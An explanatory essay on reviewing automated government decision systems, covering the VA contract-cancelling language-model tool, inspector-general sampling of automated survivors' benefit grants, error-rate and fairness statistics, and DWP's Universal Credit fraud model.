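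The register contains facts that outsiders would otherwise struggle to gather. Departments had built 43% of the systems and obtained 38% from outside suppliers, including 46 systems from Microsoft. About 44% were in development and 39% were in production. The border agency's entry for SSAName3, a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, shows that it draws on 28 banks of personal data. An auditor who learns of the tool from this entry can ask for its records.

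Departments disclosed much less about how people use the systems. Their entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure, and the entry for SSAName3 includes almost nothing about how officers check its flags. Nearly a quarter of entries don't specify the data involved. Many cover error-prone tasks, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning that the system might make mistakes. The researchers also saw few completed impact assessments, even though the Canadian directive requires departments to publish them for the systems it covers.

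Some systems may be missing. Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name. The department may have left it out or described it in other words, but either way, an applicant who searches for "Chinook" will find nothing.

Das and colleagues studied what departments disclosed in the register, not their internal files, so an entry that omits training is weak evidence that staff had none. Coding the entries also required judgement, and the researchers did not measure how consistently different people would have done it. They argue that such registers can create an appearance of accountability without giving people the means to contest a decision. That seems right if officials treat publication as the end of the job. The register is valuable as an index of what to review, and it would be more valuable if each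 entry linked to a testable purpose and the results of the latest review.

### Prompts, model versions and the text a model saw

A reviewer can recalculate the output of a simple rule-based system from the inputs and the right version of the rules. Reviewing a language model's output requires a fuller record, as a case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote a tool to find VA contracts that could be cancelled. In June 2025 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable".

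The tool used a language model in two passes, first to extract details such as the contract's value and then to judge whether the VA could do without the contract. ProPublica obtained the code and the prompts (the written instructions to the model) and showed them to experts in AI and government procurement. Three parts of that material were essential to understanding the errors.

The prompt contained the criteria, which told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care but did not define core medical services or explain which support services hospitals depend on. The model flagged contracts for internet connections at VA offices because they were several steps removed from patient care. The prompt shows that much of the fault lay in the instructions, whereas a reviewer who had only the list of flagged contracts might have concluded that the model was malfunctioning.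 Earlier versions of a prompt are also worth keeping. ProPublica found that the corrections added after past errors all dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts, so the revisions all pushed it toward flagging more.

Lavingia's code also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and described the lifts as critical safety devices. The model marked every detail as "not found" and flagged the contract anyway, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. A reviewer who compared that answer with the full contract would think the model had misread it, when it may never have received the relevant passage.

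The model may also have contributed to the errors. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. To find out whether a newer model would have avoided this, a tester has to know which model and settings the VA used. Because suppliers retire old models, the agency also has to store the original output.

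VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the effort as a "commonsense precedent". He told ProPublica that decisions to cancel or shrink a contract follow several reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend acting on the code's output alone. He said VA staff corrected the wrong values and nobody ended a contract without human review.

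The department's account may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The overlap doesn't show that the tool caused those cancellations, since the VA might have chosen the same contracts without it. Employees told the reporters that they could not see who made the final decisions. A record of who reviewed each flag, what they read and why they agreed would largely settle whether the account is accurate.

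### Cost, privacy and overload

Keeping full records can be expensive and dangerous, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. Storing everything can require enormous capacity, and reviewers may be unable to find what matters in it. Detailed logs about benefit claimants or migrants could do serious harm if they leaked, and police or surveillance agencies might want them for their own purposes.

Storage is the weakest part of the objection when the records are text. The VA said it was reviewing 76,000 contracts, and the first 10,000 characters of every one would total about 760 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Most of the expense is staff time, because somebody has to design the fields, connect old software to them and keep the result secure. That could be a large job for a system as old as ISIS.

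Sampling reduces both the cost and the privacy risk. An agency could keep the short fields for every case, but keep bulky or intimate material, such as call recordings and scanned medical letters, only for a random 2% of cases and any case under appeal. Sampling the short fields as well would be a mistake, because the agency could not find everyone affected by a fault. In the Australian case, a 2% sample would have contained about 530 of the 26,409 overpayments, enough to reveal the fault but not to identify all the people affected.

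Retention limits involve a harder trade-off. If Services Australia had deleted its calculation records after seven years, then by January 2023, when it went looking for the people affected, it would have lost everything from before 2016, including more than five years of the fault. A reasonable compromise is to delete names, letters and free text once the appeal period and the next full review are over, and to keep a reduced record of versions, key inputs and outputs for longer. The agency couldn't use the reduced record to repay individuals, but it could still tell when a fault began and roughly how many people it affected. Where a fault might have left people underpaid, there is a good case for keeping their names linked to the record.

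Controlling access to the records helps prevent misuse by insiders and other agencies. Cobbe and colleagues recommend encryption, limits on who can open the records, and a log of everyone who does. Most reviewers can work with case numbers instead of names, while a separate office holds the key that connects the two. The agency should also list investigating individuals as an excluded use of the records. Otherwise, records it created to check its own decisions could become evidence against the people in them.

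## Re-deciding a sample of real cases

A reviewer with a testable purpose and a usable record can decide the agency's past cases again. A qualified reviewer reaches an independent answer from the evidence, then compares it with the original decision. Few agencies could repeat thousands of cases, so reviewers use a sample to estimate how often the system is wrong. How well this works depends heavily on who re-decides the cases and how. Services Australia's yearly samples missed the superannuation fault, perhaps because its reviewers had no way to calculate a pension without ISIS.

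The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) applied the method to a system that can grant claims with no human involved. The claims are for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to the survivors of people who died in the line of duty or from an injury or illness caused by their military service. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that pays benefits, handles many of these claims with software that extracts data from the application and the death certificate and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets every rule, the software grants it, authorises the payment and generates the letter. Any other claim goes to VBA staff.

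### Choosing the cases

The reviewer first defines the population, the exact set of decisions that the result will describe. The inspectors chose automated grants of the survivors' benefit from September 2023 through August 2024. VA's database held 8,488 of them, but some of the cases the inspectors sampled were outside the review's scope, so they estimated that 8,119 were within it.

A narrow definition of the population limits what a review's result means. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) examined automated claims for veterans' funeral costs and found errors in an estimated 83% of them. The population included only claims with a funeral bill on file, from people who were eligible for at least one of the benefits. The 83% therefore doesn't describe claims without a bill, and the review could not have found payments to people who were entitled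 to nothing.

Next, the reviewer can divide the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. The inspectors suspected from early tests that the survivors' system made more mistakes when hypertension (high blood pressure) had caused or contributed to the death. Only 1,003 of the 8,488 grants involved hypertension in this way. A simple random sample of 160 would have contained about 19 of them, too few to learn much about mistakes in such cases, so the inspectors drew 80 hypertension cases and 80 others.

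Within a stratum, every case should have the same chance of selection, so a computer should ideally pick from the full list before anyone opens a file. A manager who chooses "typical" cases will probably leave out the odd ones, where faults are more likely. Appeals can't replace a random sample either. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports on a different VA tool, which gathers evidence for the staff who decide disability claims. VA's appeals data recorded more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. Yet Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, testified in April 2026 that errors in general were decreasing. Both could be true, because the number of errors that appeals uncover depends partly on how many people appeal. A random sample of all decisions, taken the same way each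 year, would show whether the error rate was rising or falling.

The reviewer then decides each sampled case under the law and policy in force on the date of the original decision, and classifies any difference between the two decisions. The classification is more useful if it records the direction of a mistake (too much money or too little), its cause, and its consequence for the person. Recording the consequence separates errors that cost a family money, such as a wrong start date, from those that don't, such as a badly formatted internal form.

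### From 160 cases to 8,119

Hypertension cases made up half of the inspectors' sample but only 12% of the grants. Simply counting the errors would have given them too much influence on the result. The remedy is to weight each stratum's error rate by the stratum's share of the population:

estimated error rate = (N₁/N × p₁) + (N₂/N × p₂) + …

Here N is the number of decisions in the population, N₁ is the number in the first stratum, and p₁ is the share of sampled decisions in that stratum that were wrong.

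The inspectors found nine wrong payments among the 160 cases and estimated 418 in the population. They did not publish how the nine divided between the strata, but only a split of five hypertension cases and four others reproduces their estimate. That split gives error rates of 5/80, or 6.25%, and 4/80, or 5%. The overall rate is then (0.118 × 6.25%) + (0.882 × 5%), or about 5.15%, which is about 418 of the 8,119 decisions. Each sampled hypertension case represented about 12 decisions, and each of the other cases represented about 90. One more faulty case from the larger stratum and one fewer from the smaller would therefore have raised the estimate by about 77.

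An estimate this sensitive needs a range around it. For a stratified sample with n₁ cases from the first stratum, n₂ from the second and so on, the usual approximation is

standard error = √[(N₁/N)² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + (N₂/N)² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …]

With the numbers above, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of about 3.6 points at 90% confidence, so the true error rate was plausibly between 1.6% and 8.7%. The inspectors' statistician, using specialised software, got almost the same range of 1.5% to 8.8%, or 124 to 713 decisions. If the office repeated this many times with fresh samples, about 90% of the ranges would include the true error rate.

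Drawing so many hypertension cases made the overall estimate less precise. A simple random sample of 160 would have had a margin of about 2.9 points instead of 3.6, because it would have included more cases from the stratum that contains most of the decisions. The inspectors accepted the wider margin to learn more about hypertension, which was reasonable given their early tests, although the difference between five errors and four could easily be due to chance.

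The formula fails when a sample contains no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Suppose a reviewer draws a simple random sample of 80 from 8,100 decisions and all 80 are correct. If the true error rate is p, the probability of drawing 80 correct decisions is (1 − p)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 3.7%, or about 300 wrong decisions. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit, here 3/80, or 3.75%.

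The precision of an estimate from a random sample depends on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on the fraction of decisions they represent. A simple random sample of 130 with an error rate near 40% has a margin of error of about eight points at 95% confidence, whether the population is 47,300 decisions or 4.7 million. Agencies sometimes still object that a sample covers too small a fraction. *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (Military Times, 2026) describes such an objection to a review of disability decisions made by staff, not software, at the Veterans Benefits Administration. The inspector general estimated that 38% of 47,300 decisions contained at least one error, and the agency complained that inspectors had examined only 130 of them, or 0.27%.

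VBA also said that the seven sampled decisions with improper payments were only about 0.015% of all the decisions. It must have divided seven by the total of 47,300, which treats every unexamined decision as correct. The inspectors estimated that 920 decisions, about 2% of the total, had led to overpayments.

### Two percent wrong and nearly all deficient

The inspectors sorted the problems in the survivors' benefits cases into errors that led to a wrong payment, other breaches of law, and breaches of VBA's procedures manual. They found that the evidence supported the grant in most cases, but that nearly every decision or letter was deficient in some way.

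| Problem | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 | Figure in the body of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 | At least 190, or 2% |
| Decision doesn't list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 | At least 8,000 |
| Letter omits findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 | At least 7,000 |
| Decision lacks the full explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 | At least 7,900 |
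| Internal code sheet lists information in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | About 6,500 |

The 2% covers decisions that gave a family the wrong amount of money, paid someone whose eligibility the system had not verified, or started payments on the wrong date. "Nearly all" covers decisions that broke at least one rule about evidence, explanation or paperwork. If a widow received the right pension but her letter didn't mention the marriage certificate VBA had relied on, her case would count only towards the larger figure.

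*A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes one of the wrong payments. A veteran died in 2023, and the system approved payments totalling $22,692 two days after the family's request. VA had already accepted that the veteran's hypertension was connected to military service, but the death certificate gave the cause as pulmonary hypertension, a different condition. VBA would have needed a medical opinion to link the two. The recruit tool made a similar mistake with the word "officer".

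The missing findings can matter to families even when the payment is right. If VBA finds that a death was service-connected or that the claimant was an eligible dependant, later decision-makers must accept that finding unless it was a clear and unmistakable error. The automated letters had a section called "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the legal criteria. A code sheet in the wrong order is much less serious, because it is an internal document and its layout doesn't affect the family's entitlement. A single total for all these problems shows how widespread non-compliance was but is a poor measure of the harm it did.

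Most of the figures in the review are lower limits. The best single estimate of wrong payments was 5%, but because the sample contained only nine errors, the inspectors published the lowest figure consistent with it at 90% confidence, which was 2%. "At least 2%" therefore does not mean that the system paid 98% of families correctly. For money, their estimate was $6.7 million, within a range from $1.6 million to $11.8 million, and they reported "at least $2.7 million". The figure of 8,000 is also a lower limit. All 160 sampled decisions failed the evidence requirement, so applying the calculation for a sample with no errors in reverse gives a lower limit of about 98%.

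Some press reports mixed up the two findings. WFDD's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, describes claims with a deficient decision or letter as ruined, although most of those families were entitled to the money they received. The article also quotes a lawyer who said the review had included 8,100 cases, but the inspectors had examined 160 and later another 20. Lostritto (2026) wrote on a law firm's blog, in *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits*, that the system had approved thousands of claims incorrectly. Nieberg described the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the total also includes underpayments, such as missing allowances for surviving spouses who needed a caregiver.

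Even the VA Office of Inspector General's web summary is imprecise. It gives a figure of 8,000 for decisions or letters that omitted favourable findings and had other problems, whereas the full review estimates that at least 7,000 omitted favourable findings.

The inspectors reviewed the 20 additional cases, from September and October 2025, to see whether the problems had continued, and they found similar errors. Twenty cases are enough to confirm a defect that affects almost every letter, but too few to measure the rate of wrong payments. If that rate were still 5%, a random sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of containing no wrong payments.

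### Why VBA's own checks missed the problems

VBA's Pension and Fiduciary Service, which runs survivors' benefits, was already reviewing its automated decisions after each system upgrade, when it noticed a trend, and under a regular quality programme. The upgrade and trend reviews led to no recommendations for improving the automation during the inspectors' review period.

The VA Office of Inspector General traced much of the problem to the quality programme's checklist. Reviewers used it to check whether the software had extracted data correctly, followed its requirements and reached the right decision on the benefit. It did not require them to look for favourable findings in the letter or to evaluate thoroughly the evidence the letter cited. VBA's separate checklist for claims decided by staff did cover the summary of evidence and other legal and procedural requirements. In effect, VBA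 checked whether the software met its specification but seldom whether the specification met the law on notices, so a letter could omit something the law required and still pass.

VBA's defence was that checklists for staff decisions look for "human variance", which fixed rules do not produce. That is a fair reason for using different methods. If the software fills in the same template every time, a lawyer could check whether it has a section for favourable findings by reading one letter instead of 500. But somebody still has to do that legal check, and repeat it when the law or the template changes.

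In April 2020, a VBA analyst reported in the agency's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate, not all the evidence VBA had received. (The review dates the automation to May 2020, but VBA says it began work on these decisions in November 2019.) The Pension and Fiduciary Service took no action, reasoning that the letter would list the application and the decision would list the death certificate, and that together these satisfied the law. VBA closed the report the same month, and the problem remained when the inspectors' review period began more than three years later.

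That reasoning left gaps. The inspectors found that documents showing the claimant was the surviving spouse were often missing from the list, and that the letters used vague descriptions such as "The application" without the form number or date of receipt the manual required. The date matters because it can affect when payments should start. A closed defect report is worth including in any re-decision exercise. If it was closed because of a legal interpretation, a lawyer outside the project should check that interpretation against actual letters.

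Finding an error did not guarantee that it would be fixed either. In 2022, VBA's team for automated burial claims found that some letters gave no decision on transport costs. The software change to fix this was still pending in December 2024, according to the VA Office of Inspector General.

### Claims the system did not grant

The survivors' sample included only granted claims, so the review can't show how the system handled claims it did not grant. Nieberg reported that the overpayments might mean the system was also rejecting legitimate claims, but that the inspectors had found no examples. Under the process the inspectors described, the software sent VBA staff any claim it could not grant, rather than refusing it.

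A faulty rule could still harm an eligible family by sending its claim to a slower queue, where staff might wrongly refuse it. To find such cases, a reviewer would need another sample, drawn from the claims the software passed to staff. The reviewer would re-decide each claim and check whether the software should have granted it, whether staff reached the right answer and how long the family waited. Errors of this kind are harder to find in systems that select people for investigation, because nobody may ever establish the facts about those not selected.

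Because the burial review's sample included refusals, it found families who were owed transport costs but received nothing for them, whom a sample of transport payments would have missed. A new law had entitled more families to the cost of transporting a veteran's remains since January 2023, but VBA's rules for the software did not reflect the change until August. The inspectors re-examined 150 burial claims and estimated that the software had wrongly denied transport costs in 4,000 of about 12,500 claims, though VBA had corrected those denials before the inspection. In another 1,300 claims, VBA had never paid the transport costs it owed. Including mistakes in other burial payments, VBA underpaid about 16% of the claims, by an estimated total of $1.9 million.

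### VBA's objections and the present position

VBA raised "significant concerns" about the method of the survivors' review. It said the inspectors had not explained how they determined that hypertension claims were more prone to error, or how the two strata compared. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that it had made no such finding and had drawn extra hypertension cases to test an early suspicion. It said it had explained the plan to VBA's chief of quality sampling at the start and had heard no objection until VBA's formal comments.

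The inspector general seems right about the finding, and the weighting keeps the extra hypertension cases from distorting the overall rate. VBA's request for the results by stratum was still reasonable. They would have fit in a two-row table and shown VBA that hypertension claims probably did not need priority.

VBA also maintained that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say whether they belong in the decision or in the letter. Even if that is right, an attachment that only sets out the general criteria contains no finding about the particular family. VBA's own staff had also agreed with the inspectors about the evidence lists in March 2025 and about the favourable findings two months later, which is hard to reconcile with VBA's position.

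In March 2025, the month of the inspectors' first briefing, VA also dropped the rule that required a full explanation in every decision on a survivors' claim. The inspectors accepted that a shorter explanation may often be enough. VBA staff told them that human claims processors often used the short form as well, so staff decisions might often have failed the old rule too. The inspectors did not re-decide a sample of staff decisions, so their results show that the automated decisions fell short of the rules, but not whether they were better or worse than staff decisions would have been.

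The VA Office of Inspector General's web page showed this position in August 2026.

| Recommendation | VBA's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Make automated decisions and letters comply with the law and the manual | Agreed in part, with changes due by October 31, 2026 | Open |
| Revise the checklist so that automated decisions get the same scrutiny as others | Agreed, but said the two checklists need not be identical | Closed as implemented, July 8, 2026 |
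| Ask VA's lawyers whether its plan for Congress complied with the law, and correct it if needed | Agreed in principle | Closed as implemented, July 8, 2026 |

The recommendation that would change what families receive is still open. VBA said it would move to a new platform in April 2026 and improve the decisions and letters after that. The old error rate will then describe software that is no longer in use, and only a new sample can show whether the changes worked. The revised checklist could help with that, but closing the checklist recommendation doesn't show that VBA's reviewers now catch more errors.

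### What VA told Congress

The last recommendation concerns the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. The act required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to send Congress a plan for modernising its benefits technology and to describe how it would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that employees should continue to approve claims. The inspectors found that neither VA's *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* (2023) nor a 2024 supplement disclosed that software was granting some survivors' claims by itself.

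VBA replied that its lawyers had examined the issue in August 2022, a week before the act became law. They regarded the principles as aspirational because the text uses "should", and concluded that VA could still process and pay certain survivors' benefits automatically. VBA added that it had automatically granted another category of survivors' benefit since 2014, using a process that Congress later wrote into law. These are decent arguments that the automation was legal, but they do not explain why the plan left it out when Congress had asked VA to describe how it would apply these principles.

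VA officials have also described automation in ways that could mislead. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* quotes Devlin telling a House committee in 2026, "The automation will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim." She had already signed the memorandum that sent the inspectors VBA's comments, which describe grants to survivors that are automated from end to end. Lawmakers had asked her about denials of veterans' claims, so she may have meant only disability claims. But her testimony also covered survivors' benefits, and her answer, as reported, does not exclude them.

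VA's deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, was more precise when he told a House subcommittee that summer that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. His statement is consistent with fully automated grants of survivors' benefits, but only a listener who knew the difference between the two benefits would notice that it didn't cover those grants.

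### When reviewers disagree

Re-decision treats the reviewer's answer as the right one, but qualified people sometimes disagree. The burial form asks whether the claimant is responsible for the cost of transporting the veteran's remains. In 11 of the 150 sampled cases, the claimant had ticked "no" but enclosed a funeral bill that showed a transport charge. The VA Office of Inspector General considered these errors because one section of VBA's manual allowed a bill to count as a claim. VBA disagreed in November 2024, citing another section under which a "no" meant a denial. When the inspectors asked managers and staff at the office that handles burial claims what they would do, they gave conflicting answers.

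A month later VBA issued guidance that allowed such claims, but it maintained that its earlier answer had followed the policy at the time. The inspectors reported the 11 cases separately as potential underpayments. Counting them as errors would have raised the share of underpaid claims from 16% to as much as 23%. Reporting disputed cases separately seems the best approach, because they expose a fault in the manual that programmers can't fix until someone decides what the policy is.

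An agency can measure disagreement by giving the same cases to two reviewers who do not confer. The percentage on which they agree can look deceptively high. If each reviewer grants 90% of claims, they would agree on 82% by chance even if they never read the files (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

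If reviewers agree on 91% of these claims and would agree on 82% by chance, their kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect, which suggests that the rules need clarifying before anyone trusts the error rate.

Reviewers' own mistakes matter most when the system is fairly accurate. Suppose the software gets 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong and a reviewer gets 5% wrong, independently. They will disagree in about 6.8% of cases, and the reviewer will be wrong in most of those. A second reviewer should therefore check every disagreement, along with some of the cases where the first reviewer and the software agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. In the survivors' review, VBA's quality staff checked the errors the inspectors had found and agreed with them, which makes the finding of nine wrong payments more credible.

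Reviewers should also decide each case before they see the system's answer. Someone who knows that the software granted a claim may read the file for reasons to agree. In the pulmonary hypertension case, a reviewer who saw "granted" next to a record of service-connected hypertension could easily miss the word "pulmonary" on the death certificate. Without the answer, the reviewer would have to work out what the veteran died of and whether military service had caused it.

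Re-deciding a case blind takes some preparation. A benefits file usually contains the original decision, the letter and the payments, so a colleague has to assemble a copy of the evidence without them. The reviewer records a decision, an amount and a start date, and cannot change them after opening the original. The reviewer then checks the letter and the stated reasons. The published method of the survivors' review does not mention a blind stage. If the system's answers influenced the inspectors at all, the true rate of wrong payments was probably higher than their estimate.

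An agency can hide the system's answer in a random half of the cases to test whether seeing it sways reviewers. If they find errors in 25 of 200 cases when the answer is hidden and in only 10 of 200 when it is shown, the answer is probably influencing them.

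## Hidden errors and unequal outcomes

VA's inspectors could re-decide any grant they sampled because the evidence was already on file. But when a system chooses whom to investigate, the agency knows the right answer only for the cases that someone investigated, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. The missing answers hide errors and make it hard to tell whether those errors affect some groups more than others.

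### The errors nobody investigates

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 5,000 are wrong. A learned model flags 10,000 claims, and investigators find that 2,000 of those are wrong. The model has missed the other 3,000 wrong claims, but the investigators can't tell this from their files. The model looks successful because its hit rate, the share of flagged claims that turn out to be wrong, is 20%, compared with 5% for claims picked at random.

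The agency can estimate how many wrong claims the model missed by investigating a random sample of the 90,000 claims it did not flag. About 3.3% of these are wrong, so a sample of 600 should contain about 20 wrong claims. Each sampled claim represents 150 unflagged claims, which gives an estimate of 3,000 missed errors. With so few errors in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be from 1,700 to 4,300. Even at 1,700, the model would be missing 46% of all wrong claims.

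A manager with a savings target has an obvious reason to cancel these checks. Investigators would have found about 120 wrong claims if they had checked 600 flagged cases instead, and the random checks trouble 580 people whose claims are correct. But the checks add only 6% to the investigators' workload, and an agency could spread them over the year at 50 a month. They seem worthwhile because they show how much the model misses.

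Retraining can make the blind spot permanent. Suppose half of the 5,000 wrong claims involve undeclared earnings and half involve overstated rent. The model catches 1,900 of the earnings errors but only 100 of the rent errors. If the agency retrains it on the 10,000 investigated claims, 95% of the errors in the training data concern earnings, so the new model will probably flag odd earnings again and miss most of the overstated rents, though its hit rate might rise. Labelling every uninvestigated claim as correct would be worse, because the training data would include 2,400 overstated rents marked as accurate.

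In the random sample, about 16 of the 20 errors would involve rent. Sixteen examples are too few to train a model on, but the agency could use them to decide where to look next.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, described the same loop in policing. If officers pay extra attention to one neighbourhood, they record more crime there, and a model trained on those records sends them back, even if the neighbourhood's real crime level is average. He also described a British medical school that used past admissions decisions to build a program for sorting applications in the 1980s. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors apparently had. Random checks cannot solve this problem. If fraud investigators are quicker to disbelieve some claimants, their decisions on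 a random sample will contain the same prejudice, so the agency needs a second reviewer who decides the cases blind.

### Three ways to compare groups

A reviewer can compare how a system treats two groups, A and B, with three measures.

The ratio of selection rates compares how often the system flags each group:

selection-rate ratio = (flagged cases in A / all cases in A) ÷ (flagged cases in B / all cases in B)

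The hit rate measures how often a flag is right:

hit rate = flagged cases that are wrong / all flagged cases

The false-positive rate measures how often people with correct cases get flagged anyway:

false-positive rate = flagged cases that are correct / all correct cases

These can conflict even when the model works equally well for both groups. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 claims and the model catches half of the wrong ones.

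| | Group A | Group B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Flagged claims | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Flagged claims that are wrong | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 100/800 = 12.5% | 50/900 = 5.6% | 2.25 |

The agency can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups. A claimant in group A who has done nothing wrong can reply that she is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as a similar claimant in group B. The following identity explains why:

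false-positive rate = [error rate / (1 − error rate)] × [(1 − hit rate) / hit rate] × share of wrong claims caught

If the two groups have different error rates, a model with the same hit rate in both that also catches the same share of wrong claims in both must have different false-positive rates, unless every flag is right. The agency could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging only 44 correct claims in group A. But if it still caught 100 wrong claims there, the group's hit rate would rise to 69%, and a flag in group A would be more likely to be right than one in group B. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more for the benefit in question, because that can't be determined statistically.

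The measures also require different data. An agency can calculate selection rates within minutes because it doesn't need to know which claims were correct. Hit rates require the results of its investigations. False-positive rates also require knowing how many unflagged claims are correct, which takes a check of a random sample of them.

A low hit rate for one group is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove bias, because hit rates are averages. Suppose the model flags every claim with at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If most flagged claims in one group are just above 30%, while another group includes many blatant frauds at 90%, the first group will have a lower hit rate even though the same cut-off applied to both.

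The gap between two groups can also look different when measured as a ratio rather than a difference. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) studied schemes that rank people and serve the highest-ranked until the budget runs out. They showed mathematically that the relative gap between two groups' chances of being served can grow without limit as the budget shrinks.

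The same arithmetic applies to fraud checks. Suppose an agency has 500 claimants in each of two towns, and the model puts 90 people from the first town and 10 from the second in its top risk category. If the agency has staff for 50 checks and makes them all within that category, it would check 9% of the first town's claimants and 1% of the second's. If it has staff for 550, it would check the whole category and half of everyone else, which is 59% of the first town's claimants and 51% of the second's. The difference is eight percentage points in both cases, but the ratio falls from 9 to about 1.2. A reviewer should therefore publish the rates as well as the ratio.

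### Britain's model for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover costs until their first payment, and in 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. A machine learning model scores requests for fraud risk, and DWP sends high-scoring requests to staff before paying. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* dates the model to 2021–22 and says DWP trained it on past claimants' data and fraud referrals. This training data makes the model vulnerable to selective labels.

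It took outside pressure to get DWP's fairness results published. In one annual report, the department said only that they "do not present any immediate concerns", according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. DWP promised to publish its analysis after a committee of MPs concluded that it had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reported. Public Law Project also obtained an internal analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. That analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

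DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group. One compares how often the model flagged the group's requests, and the other compares hit rates, or how often those flags were correct. DWP counts a flag as correct if staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of hit rates |
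|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–24 | Age 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Age 25–34 | Age 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Age 45–54 | Age 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Age 55–65 | Age 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Age 66 and over | Age 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The figure of 49 is less alarming than it looks, because people over 65 made only 0.1% of the requests. They can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying, because the model flagged their requests nearly three times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, but their flagged requests were only 0.58 times as likely to be refused.

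DWP regards a result as "good" when both ratios point in the same direction, because the model is then flagging more people where staff find more fraud and fewer where they find less. That test seems too lenient. Couples passed because the model flagged them slightly less often than single people and staff refused them much less often after a flag. But if 20% of the flags on single claimants were right, fewer than 5% of those on couples were, and couples went through a needless check about as often as single people.

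DWP did not publish false-positive rates, but its two ratios allow a rough comparison. Flags on people aged 55 to 65 were less often right, so this group was more than 2.8 times as likely as people aged 35 to 44 to have a request flagged and then approved. Non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals to have this happen. As in the example of groups A and B, honest foreign claimants faced more checks even though the hit rates were equal.

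Even the equal hit rates depend on staff making correct decisions. If staff find foreign documents harder to verify and refuse more genuine requests as a result, the model will look more accurate for non-UK nationals than it is.

### DWP's safeguards and its evidence

DWP's main safeguard is that a member of staff decides every flagged request. Staff aren't told the score, or even that the model made the referral, and they also receive some low-risk requests chosen at random. This is good practice for the same reason that blind re-decision is. A refused claimant can ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the Universal Credit claim. When staff approve a flagged request, the median delay is one day, but that figure doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and it leaves out people whom staff wrongly refused.

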